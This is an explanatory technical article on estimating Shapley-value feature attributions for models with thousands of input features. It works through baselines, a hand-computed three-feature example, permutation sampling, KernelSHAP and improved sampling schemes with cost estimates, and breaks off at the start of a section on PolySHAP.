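# Explaining Model Predictions with Thousands of Input Features: Sampling Methods and Their Limits

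## What is being explained, and why does the number of features matter?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Many attribution methods need no access to the model's internals. They work by hiding some parts of the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods built on this principle, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used.

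Each feature can be present or absent independently of the others, so each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Three features have eight combinations. A small photograph has thousands of pixels, so there are far too many combinations to try them all.

### From an image to a value function

A trained classifier for handwritten digits is a function that turns an image, for example a grey-scale 7 with 28 pixels on each side, into ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the prediction. The goal is to explain the score for one chosen class, here "seven", on this one image, rather than how the classifier works in general.

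A feature is one unit of the input that the explanation scores, and n is the number of features. Whoever sets up the explanation chooses what counts as a feature. Treating every pixel of the image as a feature gives n = 784. Dividing the same image into three regions gives n = 3, which keeps the calculation short enough to fit on a page. One region contains the horizontal bar of the 7, another contains its slanted stroke, and the third contains a smudge at the foot that makes the figure look slightly like a 2.

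A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to hide. A classifier that takes 784 numbers will not run on 500, so the hidden features must be filled with other values, called the baseline. Covert and colleagues list the fillings in use: zeros, a default such as grey, a blurred copy of the image, values drawn from a dataset, and patches painted in by a generative model. They point out that blurring doesn't fully hide anything, since large objects remain visible. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that with a fixed baseline, each mask requires one model run, meaning one evaluation of the classifier on one masked image. Averaging over several fillings drawn from data requires several runs per mask.

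The value function, written v, ties these pieces together. For each set S of kept features, v(S) is the model's output on the masked image. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) gives the usual form for image classifiers:

$$v(S) = [f(x_S)]_y$$

Here f is the classifier, x_S is the image with the features in S kept and the baseline everywhere else, and y is the chosen class. The class stays fixed, so v(S) is still the score for "seven" even if the classifier gives a masked 7 a higher score for "one". The score is typically a logit, the network's raw output before any conversion to a probability, so it can be negative.

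### The Shapley value

With n features, v has 2ⁿ values, far too many to show anyone. The most popular way to reduce them to one number per feature comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and v(S) is what the group S earns together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP based on this method, though Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the idea to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

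The procedure is easy to picture. Start from an image that is all baseline. Uncover the features one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score changes at the moment feature i appears. The Shapley value of i, written φᵢ, is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, with N for the set of all features and |S| for the size of S:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

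The term in brackets is the change from revealing feature i when the features in S are already visible. The fraction is the share of all n! feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Four properties single this rule out:

- Efficiency. The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the score of the full image and the score of the all-baseline image.
- Symmetry. Two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
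- Dummy. A feature that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Linearity. If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

No other rule has all four properties. (Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives Shapley's original list as three, with efficiency worded so that it also covers dummies.) Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which shows how the scores divide joint effects. It uses simple games in which some group T earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. The dummy property gives nothing to anyone outside T, and symmetry and efficiency then require an equal split of the 1 among the members. Every value function, after its all-baseline value is subtracted, is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its scores. Each feature therefore always gets half of a joint effect of two features,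 or a tenth of a joint effect of ten.

The theorem applies to a given v, but v depends on how we choose to hide features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this choice can change the scores, using a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features. When v(S) was the average prediction over patients who matched the patient being explained on the features in S, the ignored features received non-zero scores. When hidden features were set to fixed baseline values instead, the ignored features received zero. Each set of scores is the unique Shapley solution for its own v.

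### Three features by hand

The table gives invented scores for "seven" under all eight masks of the earlier image of a 7 in three pieces. In each mask, 1 marks a kept feature and 0 marks a hidden one, with black as the baseline. The last column gives the scores from a second classifier, discussed below.

| Bar, stroke, smudge | Features kept | Score, first classifier | Score, second classifier |
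|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | bar | 3 | 5 |
| 0 1 0 | stroke | 2 | 4 |
| 0 0 1 | smudge | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | bar, stroke | 8 | 8 |
| 1 0 1 | bar, smudge | 2 | 4 |
| 0 1 1 | stroke, smudge | 1 | 3 |
| 1 1 1 | all three | 7 | 7 |

For the first classifier, adding the bar to nothing raises the score from 1 to 3, a change of 2. Adding it to the stroke raises the score by 6, to the smudge by 2, and to stroke and smudge together by 6. With three features the weights in the formula are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the bar's Shapley value is

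$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6 = 4.$$

The corresponding changes for the stroke are 1, 5, 1 and 5, which average to 3. The smudge lowers the score by 1 whatever else is visible, so it gets −1. The three scores sum to 6, which is how much higher the full image scores than the black one.

The bar alone adds 2 to the black image and the stroke alone adds 1, but together they add 7. The surplus of 4 is their interaction, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. The Shapley value splits this surplus equally, giving the bar a score of 4 and the stroke a score of 3. You can't tell from these scores alone that the two features interact.

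A faster rule hides one feature at a time from the full image and records the drop in the model's output, which takes only n + 1 model runs. For the first classifier, this gives 6 for the bar, 5 for the stroke and −1 for the smudge. These add up to 10, but the actual difference is 6, because with so few masks the rule counts the whole interaction twice.

### The baseline changes the answer

All these numbers depend on the choice of black as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½; against (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both calculations are correct. With any fixed baseline, a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, since hiding it changes nothing. In a linear-model example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022),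 a person of average height and weight gets zero for both when the baseline is the average. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same effect in an image network for integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the network's gradients on the way from baseline to image. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even where they make up the object. There is also no safe default baseline. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how fast the class score fell. The ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels, and every existing baseline they tried either left information in the image or produced images unlike the network's training data. An estimate can therefore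 match the exact Shapley values to several decimal places and still be based on a poor comparison, such as this 7 with a black square. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which covers networks that solve physical equations, reports almost the same faithfulness under a zero baseline and a mean baseline, each measured against its own reference, but warns that the two resulting maps need not be correlated. It recommends publishing the baseline along with the scores.

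### Three meanings of "full explanation"

Even after the value function is fixed, "explaining a prediction in full" can refer to any of at least three goals, and a method can achieve one while falling far short of the others.

Someone who asks how much each pixel pushed the output up or down needs an accurate score for every feature. That means n scores, each close to the exact Shapley value for the stated value function. For the first classifier, the scores are 4, 3 and −1.

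Someone who wants to know which features work together, and how strongly, can use the full list of interactions. In the example, the list is short: separate effects of 2, 1 and −1, a joint effect of 4 for bar and stroke, and zero for every other combination. This list and the all-black score of 1 are enough to rebuild the whole column of the table. But in general the list has an entry for every subset of features, so it is as long as the table and does not summarise it.

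Someone who wants to know which features were enough to settle the prediction can use a proved minimal sufficient subset. A subset is sufficient if holding its features fixed keeps the prediction unchanged whatever allowed values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose the label is "seven" whenever the score is at least 4, and each feature can only keep its original value or be set to black. For the first classifier, the bar and stroke together are sufficient because the score is 8 without the smudge and 7 with it. The subset is also minimal because neither feature is sufficient alone.

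The second classifier starts at 1 and adds 4 for the bar, 3 for the stroke and −1 for the smudge. Its Shapley values are therefore 4, 3 and −1, the same as the first classifier's, so even exact Shapley values would not distinguish the two. But the second classifier has no interactions, and the bar alone is a sufficient subset because the score never falls below 4 while the bar is visible.

Definitions of sufficiency differ mainly in what values the other features may take. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) lets a pixel have either its original value or one predefined masking value, much as in the example above. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) measure sufficiency as the probability that the prediction holds when the other features take values drawn from a chosen distribution, and search for minimal sets that pass a threshold. They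 also show that, for a yes-or-no prediction, a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of a random subset. They regard that average as an indirect summary and prefer to identify the subsets themselves. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reserves the term "complete explanation" for a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

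What a proof must cover depends on these allowed values. A pixel in an ordinary greyscale image file has 256 possible values. If just ten pixels are free to vary, there are about 10²⁴ possible images, so a proof has to establish how the network behaves on all of them without running it on each.

### How many features an image has

A few image sizes recur in research on this problem. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, often take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so it can count as one feature or three.

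| Input | Features (n) | Digits in 2ⁿ, the number of masks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 237 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 1,024 | 309 |
| 100 × 100 pixels | 10,000 | 3,011 |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 50,176 | 15,105 |
| 224 × 224, each colour value separately | 150,528 | 45,314 |

The 100 by 100 image is an example of the order of magnitude. There is no agreed threshold at 10,000 features, and nothing changes abruptly at that number.

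Exact Shapley values become impractical well below any of these sizes. Sarpong and Commey put the limit at about 20 features, which means 1,048,576 masks. At a thousand model runs a second, those take about 17 minutes, while 30 features take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the number of masks is about 10²³⁶. Faster hardware would not make this feasible, because a machine that had performed a billion billion model runs every second since the beginning of the universe would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

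Covert and colleagues say that the Shapley value requires all 2ⁿ subsets if nothing is known about the model in advance. This condition matters for the second classifier, because anyone who knew beforehand that its scores simply add up could calculate every Shapley value from four model runs. The scores of a trained image network are not guaranteed to add up in this way, so Shapley values for its pixels have to be estimated from a tiny fraction of the masks, unless someone first reduces the number of features or finds usable structure inside the network.

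## What does random sampling cost at 10,000 features?

A Shapley value is an average, so a random sample is enough to estimate it. The sample size needed depends on how much the averaged values vary, not on how many there are, so sampling still works when the number of masks has 3,011 digits. The two basic estimators are permutation sampling, which follows the definition of the Shapley value directly, and KernelSHAP, which turns the problem into a regression.

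### Permutation sampling

Random sampling follows the uncovering procedure that defines the Shapley value, but averages each feature's changes over m random orders instead of all n! of them. Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, credit the general method to Castro and colleagues in 2009. The program runs the model once on the all-baseline input, then once after uncovering each of the n features in each order, for a total of mn + 1 runs. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, uses 25 orders by default, which means 250,001 runs for 10,000 features. The program needs little memory because it keeps only a running total for each feature.

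In the earlier example of the 7, the bar adds 2 to the score if it appears before the stroke and 6 if it appears after. Each happens in half of all orders, so the bar's effects average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. After 25 orders, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is 2/√25 = 0.4, a tenth of the bar's score. Those 25 orders take 76 runs, while the full table takes only eight, so sampling saves runs only when n is much larger.

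For any feature i, if σᵢ is the standard deviation of its effect over random orders, then

$$\text{standard error of } \hat\phi_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note in *Shapley Values* that the estimate is unbiased and that its errors approach a normal distribution as m grows, so about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth. The sampled changes provide an estimate of σᵢ.

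Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, objected that the normal distribution is exact only in the limit, and that nobody knows how far off it is for a finite sample. They derived sample sizes that are guaranteed to be large enough. For the error on one feature to stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

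$$m \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first formula, from Chebyshev's inequality, requires the standard deviation σ. The second, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires only the range r, the gap between the feature's smallest and largest possible effects.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP along with SHAP itself. It approximates the value function with a surrogate, a simpler function in which the features' effects just add up:

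$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

The coefficients β are chosen to make g match the model's outputs as closely as possible, in the sense of least squares, with each mask weighted by

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The empty and full masks have infinite weight. As Sarpong and Commey explain, this forces β₀ to equal v(∅) and the other coefficients to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression includes every mask, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

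The surrogate can give the right scores even when it fits the model poorly, as the first classifier shows. With three features, the six masks between empty and full all have weight 1/3, and the best fit has the correct coefficients of 4, 3 and −1. But this fit predicts 5 for the bar alone, where the classifier gives 3, and it is also too high by 2 on three other masks.

In practice the regression uses a random sample of k masks:

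1. Run the model on the all-baseline input and the full input.
2. Choose a mask size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then keep s features at random.
3. Run the model on that mask, and repeat until there are k masks.
4. Fit the coefficients by least squares under the two constraints. The sampling has already taken care of the weights, so every sampled mask now counts equally.

Step 2 is more likely to draw very small or very large masks. With 10,000 features, just over half of the sampled masks either keep at most 100 features or hide at most 100.

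Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution. With each mask as a column z of ones and zeros, and **1** for a column of ones, it is

$$\hat\beta = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^T \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^T \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

where Â is the average of zzᵀ over the sampled masks and b̂ is the average of z(v(z) − v(∅)). The entry of Â in row i and column j is the share of sampled masks that keep both i and j. The fraction shifts the coefficients so that they add up to the required total.

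The standard error is harder to work out here than for permutation sampling, since both Â and b̂ are random. Covert and Lee found in experiments that the bias was negligible and that the variance fell in proportion to 1/k. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved this rate for large samples and gave a formula for the errors, which depend on how far the surrogate misses the model's output on each mask. If the misses have a typical size τ and are unrelated to which features the mask keeps, their formula simplifies to roughly

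$$\text{standard error} \approx \tau\sqrt{\frac{2H}{k}}, \qquad H = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$$

The factor √(2H) grows slowly with n, from 3.8 for 784 features to 4.4 for 10,000 and 5.0 for 150,528. The value of τ, which measures how far the model is from being additive, matters more.

KernelSHAP gets more information from each model run than permutation sampling does, because every mask helps estimate all n scores, while a step in a random order helps estimate only one. Mayer and Wüthrich compared the two methods on an invented function of ten features, using versions that paired each mask with its complement and each order with its reverse. Permutation sampling had smaller errors per sample, but each sample took 20 model runs, compared with two for KernelSHAP, which had smaller errors for the same number of runs. This result may not hold at 10,000 features.

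### Why the regression needs about n masks

The regression estimates n scores, but the constraint on their sum leaves only n − 1 unknowns. Each mask supplies one equation, so the regression needs at least n − 1 independent masks, or 9,999 for 10,000 features. With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data equally well.

Some new masks depend on earlier ones. In the example of the 7, suppose the sample contains only the mask that keeps the bar and the mask that keeps the stroke and smudge. Because the total is fixed, both masks help estimate how it splits between the bar and the other two features, but neither helps estimate how the stroke and smudge divide the remainder.

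Adding a penalty on large coefficients always produces an answer, even with too few masks. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) add one for this reason in their analysis in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, and Covert and Lee mention that the SHAP library offers another kind. But the penalty determines any scores that the masks leave undetermined.

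If the model is exactly additive, n − 1 independent masks are also enough. Together with the two fixed runs, that makes 10,001 model runs for 10,000 features. Real networks need more, but it is less clear how many. Liu and colleagues show that on the order of n log⁴ n masks are enough for their large-sample error formula for KernelSHAP to be reliable. For n = 10,000 that is about 70 million masks, ignoring an unknown constant factor, so the guarantee is of little use at this size.

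Measured errors look better. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) tests KernelSHAP on eight tabular datasets, using decision-tree models whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. One dataset had so few features that the sample covered every mask. On the other seven, with 10n masks, the median squared error was 0.2% to 1.6% of the sum of the squared scores for the SHAP library's optimised version, and 1.8% to 8.8% for the basic version described above. However, the largest scores dominate this measure, so a method can do well on it while getting most of the small scores wrong.

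Memory is a separate problem because the matrix Â has n² entries. For 10,000 features, that is 10⁸ entries, or 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes each, which fits in a laptop's memory. For 150,528 features, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries, or 181 gigabytes.

Solving the regression also takes on the order of kn² steps, according to Musco and Witter, who say that model runs usually take most of the time. For very large inputs, the regression can take longer than the model runs. With k = 10n masks and n = 150,528 features, the model runs would take about 13 minutes at 2,000 a second, while the regression's 10n³ arithmetic steps would take over nine hours at a trillion a second. Musco and Witter note that iterative solvers can reduce this time. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) give a related estimator whose memory use grows only in proportion to n.

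### An illustration: n² model runs

The following example uses assumed numbers, not measurements. Suppose the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the full image, so that the average score is 1/n. Suppose also that each feature's effect has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n over random orders, and that we want a standard error of 10% on an average feature, or 0.1/n. Permutation sampling then needs

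$$m = \left(\frac{0.1/\sqrt{n}}{0.1/n}\right)^2 = n$$

orders. Each order takes n runs, so the total is n² runs.

With 10,000 features, the average score is 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.001, ten times as large. We need 100² = 10,000 orders to reduce the standard error to the required 0.00001, a hundredth of the standard deviation. The table assumes 2,000 model runs a second. Its fourth column shows the error on an average score if we stop after 25 orders, Captum's default.

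| Features (n) | Model runs (n²) | Time for 10% error | Error after 25 orders | Size of KernelSHAP's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 615,000 | 5 minutes | 56% | 5 MB |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 14 hours | 200% | 0.8 GB |
| 50,176 | 2.5 billion | 15 days | 450% | 20 GB |
| 150,528 | 23 billion | 131 days | 780% | 181 GB |

Doubling the number of features quadruples the computing time. This polynomial growth is much slower than the exponential growth of exact calculation. On these assumptions, one machine can handle about 10,000 features overnight, since 12 hours is enough for 9,300. A machine 100 times faster could handle only 10 times as many in the same 12 hours, or 93,000.

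The number of runs KernelSHAP needs also grows as n² if the target is the same. With 10,000 features and 100 million runs, the formula above gives the required standard error only if the surrogate typically misses by no more than about 0.023, or 2.3% of the total change in output. If it misses by 0.1, KernelSHAP needs about 20 times as many runs. Li and colleagues' analysis gives the same growth rate. Their estimator needs on the order of n/ε² runs, where ε is the total error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. If every score is 1/n and each is off by 10%, ε is 0.1/√n, so the estimator needs on the order of 100n² runs. That is an upper bound covering the worst value functions, so a typical model may need far fewer.

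Guaranteeing that an error stays below a given level takes more sampling than keeping the typical error at that level. With a standard error of 10%, about a third of the estimates miss by more than 10%. For 95% of them to be within 10%, the normal approximation requires about four times as many orders, or just over two days for 10,000 features. Chebyshev's inequality requires 20 times the original number, or 12 days. If we know only that the output stays between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires 74 billion orders, or nearly 12,000 years. That figure overstates the time needed because the range alone gives very little information about how much the effects vary.

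### What changes the answer

The least certain assumption is the standard deviation of 0.1/√n, and the result depends heavily on it.

Suppose instead that the model responds smoothly, and each feature's effect varies by about as much as its average, 1/n. Then 100 orders are enough for any number of features, and the running time grows only in proportion to n, from 8 minutes for 10,000 features to two hours for 150,528.

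At the other extreme, the output might jump from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the feature that causes the jump might differ from one order to the next. This could happen if we explain the predicted label, which is either "seven" or not, rather than the score behind it. The standard deviation is then about 1/√n, and sampling takes 100n² runs, or 58 days for 10,000 features. Illés and Kerényi measured a case like this, a voting game with 51 players in which each player either tips the vote or makes no difference. With about 100,000 random orders, the standard error for the player with the most votes was 0.00086. This implies a standard deviation of 0.27 for a single order, which fits a player who tips the vote in about 8% of orders. Reducing the error on that player's score to 10% would take more than 1,100 orders.

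So 12 hours of computing could be enough for about 930, 9,300 or 860,000 features, depending on how sharply the model's output varies. A trial run of a few dozen orders gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which can be used to forecast how long the full run will take.

The other assumptions have more predictable effects. The next table changes them one at a time for 10,000 features.

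| Change to the example | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 million | 14 hours |
| 1% error | 10 billion | 58 days |
| 30% error | 11 million | 1.5 hours |
| 50% error | 4 million | 33 minutes |
| Smaller model, 20,000 runs a second | 100 million | 1.4 hours |
| Larger model, 100 runs a second | 100 million | 12 days |
| Ten baseline fillings for each mask | 1 billion | 6 days |
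| Only scores of 0.01 or more, with 10% error | 1 million | 8 minutes |

The last row matters most in practice, because people often want to know only which features had the largest effect. A score of 0.01 is 100 times the average. Even if such a feature's effect has a standard deviation as large as its score, sampling 100 orders brings the standard error down to 10% of the score. With the same 100 orders, the standard error for an ordinary feature is 0.0001, as large as the average score, so the small scores are mostly noise. But that noise is far below 0.01, so the large scores still stand out. The better sampling rules in the next section reduce the computation further.

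Covert and Lee propose stopping KernelSHAP when the largest standard error falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores run from 0 to 0.01, the program stops at a standard error of 0.0001. The top of the ranking is then reliable, but the error on an average pixel is still about 100% of its score.

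## Which sampling rules need fewer model runs?

The estimate of 14 hours for 10,000 features was based on plain random orders. A program can need far fewer model runs if it chooses its masks more carefully or fits a surrogate that approximates the model more closely.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

In paired sampling, the program runs the model on each sampled mask and on its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask hides. The equivalent for permutation sampling is to follow each random order with its reverse.

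In the example of the 7, the bar's effect is 2 in one order and 6 in the other for any order and its reverse, so averaging a single pair gives the bar's exact score of 4. After 25 unpaired orders, the standard error was still 0.4.

KernelSHAP benefits in the same way. Suppose the sample contains two pairs: the bar with its complement (stroke and smudge), and the stroke with its complement (bar and smudge). The regression on these four masks gives exactly 4, 3 and −1, although the classifier is not additive. A different set of four masks, the three single pieces plus the mask with bar and stroke, contains only one complete pair and gives 3.6, 2.6 and −0.2.

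Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

where Sᶜ is the complement of S. Swapping a mask for its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. For the first classifier, the parts are:

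| Mask S | Complement | v(S) | v(Sᶜ) | Odd part of S | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | none | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bar | stroke, smudge | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| stroke | bar, smudge | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| bar, stroke | smudge | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Adding the bar to the black image changes the even part from 4 to 2. Adding the bar to the stroke and smudge changes it from 2 to 4, because the even part has the same value for a set of features and its complement. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel. Likewise, for any feature i and any set S without i, the change from adding i to S cancels the change from adding i to all the other features outside S.

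Only the odd part remains. It rises by exactly 4 when the bar appears, whatever else is visible, so there is no variation to average out. The odd part is half the difference between the outputs for the two masks in a pair.

The odd part is this simple whenever features interact only in pairs. Mayer and Wüthrich had proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exact scores for such models. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extended the result to all models by showing that paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a surrogate with a term for every pair of features, fitted to the same masks. With 10,000 features there are 49,995,000 such pairs, and paired KernelSHAP accounts for all of them without fitting any extra coefficients.

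Averaging an order with its reverse doesn't cancel interactions among three features. If a classifier outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Averaging the two orders gives a feature 1/2 if it comes first or last, and 0 if it comes in the middle. The estimate is no longer exact, but it has half the variance of an estimate from two independent orders.

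Pairing can also waste runs. The second classifier is additive, so its odd part contains all the information, and a mask's complement adds none. Without pairing, two masks and the two fixed runs are enough, while a regression on pairs needs two more masks. With 10,000 features, that regression needs at least 9,999 pairs, or 19,998 masks. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore warn that pairing isn't guaranteed to help. In their tests with 5,000 to 20,000 masks, though, unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset.

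### Choosing the sizes of the masks

KernelSHAP's weights favour masks that keep or hide very few features. There are not many of these, so a random sample may draw the same ones repeatedly. The "border trick" avoids this by running every mask of a given size once if random sampling would, on average, draw more masks of that size than exist.

With 10,000 features, 10,000 masks keep a single feature and another 10,000 hide a single feature. KernelSHAP's usual sampling makes about 5% of its draws from each of these two groups, so running every mask in them, instead of sampling, starts to make sense at about 196,000 total draws. There are 50 million masks that keep two features, and running all of those starts to make sense at about 2 billion draws.

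The 20,000 extreme masks are enough for a usable estimate. Each feature's estimate is the average of its effect when added alone to the baseline and its effect when added last to the otherwise complete image. These effects are 2 and 6 for the bar, 1 and 5 for the stroke, and −1 both times for the smudge. Their averages, 4, 3 and −1, are the exact scores. The estimate is exact for any model whose features interact only in pairs. At 2,000 runs a second, the 20,000 runs for 10,000 features would take ten seconds.

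Larger interactions bias the result, and more computing doesn't help because there are no more masks of these sizes to run. For the classifier that needs all three pieces, the rule gives each piece 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neural networks are likely to have this problem. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated that interactions of five or more features were still substantial in an image model and a language model, but negligible in tree models.

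Stratified sampling covers every size. It relies on the fact that the Shapley value gives each size the same total weight:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \bigl(\text{average effect of adding } i \text{ to a set of } s \text{ other features}\bigr)$$

For the bar, the averages are 2 for the empty set, 4 for sets of one feature and 6 for the set of two, and their mean is again 4. In plain permutation sampling, part of the error comes from the bar landing in early positions more often than late ones, or the reverse. Placing the bar in each position equally often removes that part of the error. In this example it accounts for two-thirds of the variance, so a third as many orders would give the same accuracy.

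With 10,000 features, it would take 10,000 orders for every feature to appear in every position once. A coarser version needs no extra model runs. It draws one random order and shifts it by 400 places at a time, which gives 25 orders in which each feature appears once in each band of 400 positions.

SVARM also stratifies by size, but uses every mask for every feature. It compares the average output of masks that contain the feature with the average of those that don't. Its weakness is that outputs usually vary much more than the change from adding one feature. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, describe this problem in the unstratified version, maximum sample reuse (MSR). The variance of MSR depends on the squared outputs, while that of permutation sampling depends on the squared changes.

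### Leverage scores

In a least-squares regression, the leverage score of a data point measures how strongly that point can pull the fit towards itself. Sampling in proportion to leverage makes it less likely that the program misses a mask the regression depends on. Musco and Witter, who introduced this as LeverageSHAP, showed that the leverage score of a mask in the Shapley regression is simply

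$$\ell(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}}$$

The scores of all masks of one size add up to 1, so the program picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random mask of that size. To correct for the change in sampling, it weights each mask of size s in proportion to 1/(s(n − s)) in the regression.

With 10,000 features, just over half of KernelSHAP's masks keep or hide at most 100 features, compared with 2% under leverage-score sampling. In tests by Witter and colleagues on eight tabular datasets, with 40 masks per feature, the average squared error relative to the sum of the squared scores was 0.088% for the SHAP library's KernelSHAP and 0.046% for LeverageSHAP.

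Leverage scores also come with a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the surrogate's weighted squared error is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible if the number of masks is on the order of

$$n\ln\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

For 10,000 features, δ = 5% and ε = 10%, that is 2.1 million masks, ignoring an unknown constant factor. Running them would take about 18 minutes at 2,000 runs a second. The guarantee applies to the fit as a whole, so individual scores may differ from their true values by more than 10%.

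### Spending runs on the top features

Finding the 100 highest-scoring features out of 10,000 doesn't require precise scores for the other 9,900. Permutation sampling makes it easy to stop refining those scores, because measuring one feature's effect in one random order takes only two model runs, one just before the feature is added and one just after.

In the earlier illustration, an average feature scores 0.0001 and a few score 0.01 or more. Suppose the effect of a feature scoring 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.01.

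1. Run 25 random orders over all features. This takes 250,001 runs and leaves a standard error of 0.002 on a score of 0.01, which is enough to tell it from an average one.
2. Keep the 200 features with the highest estimates.
3. Measure each of these in 400 new random orders, at two runs each. This takes 160,000 runs and brings the standard error down to 0.0005, or 5% of the score.

The total is about 410,000 runs, or three and a half minutes at 2,000 a second. Running 400 orders over all 10,000 features would take ten times as long. Step 3 should not reuse the measurements from step 1, since some features pass step 2 only because chance inflated those measurements. Step 2 can also drop an important feature whose effect is large but rare, because 25 orders may miss that effect entirely.

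KernelSHAP can't save runs in this way because each of its masks provides information about all features at once. It can still identify the top features well while getting the rest wrong. In the PolySHAP tests with 60 or more features, Fumagalli and colleagues found that their method identified the top five well but was clearly worse than its competitors at ranking all the features. They suspect that features with small scores account for the difference.

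### Better surrogates

KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP both use an additive surrogate. A more flexible surrogate can fit the model more closely, but its own Shapley values must be easy to compute.

KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and permutation sampling all give estimates that converge to the model's true Shapley values as the number of masks grows. Convergence rules out an error that more masks could never remove. It doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, though, because with 10,000 features no one will ever get close to running all the masks.

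**PolySHAP** adds terms for groups of features to the surrogate:

$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i + \sum_{T \subseteq S}\beta_T$$

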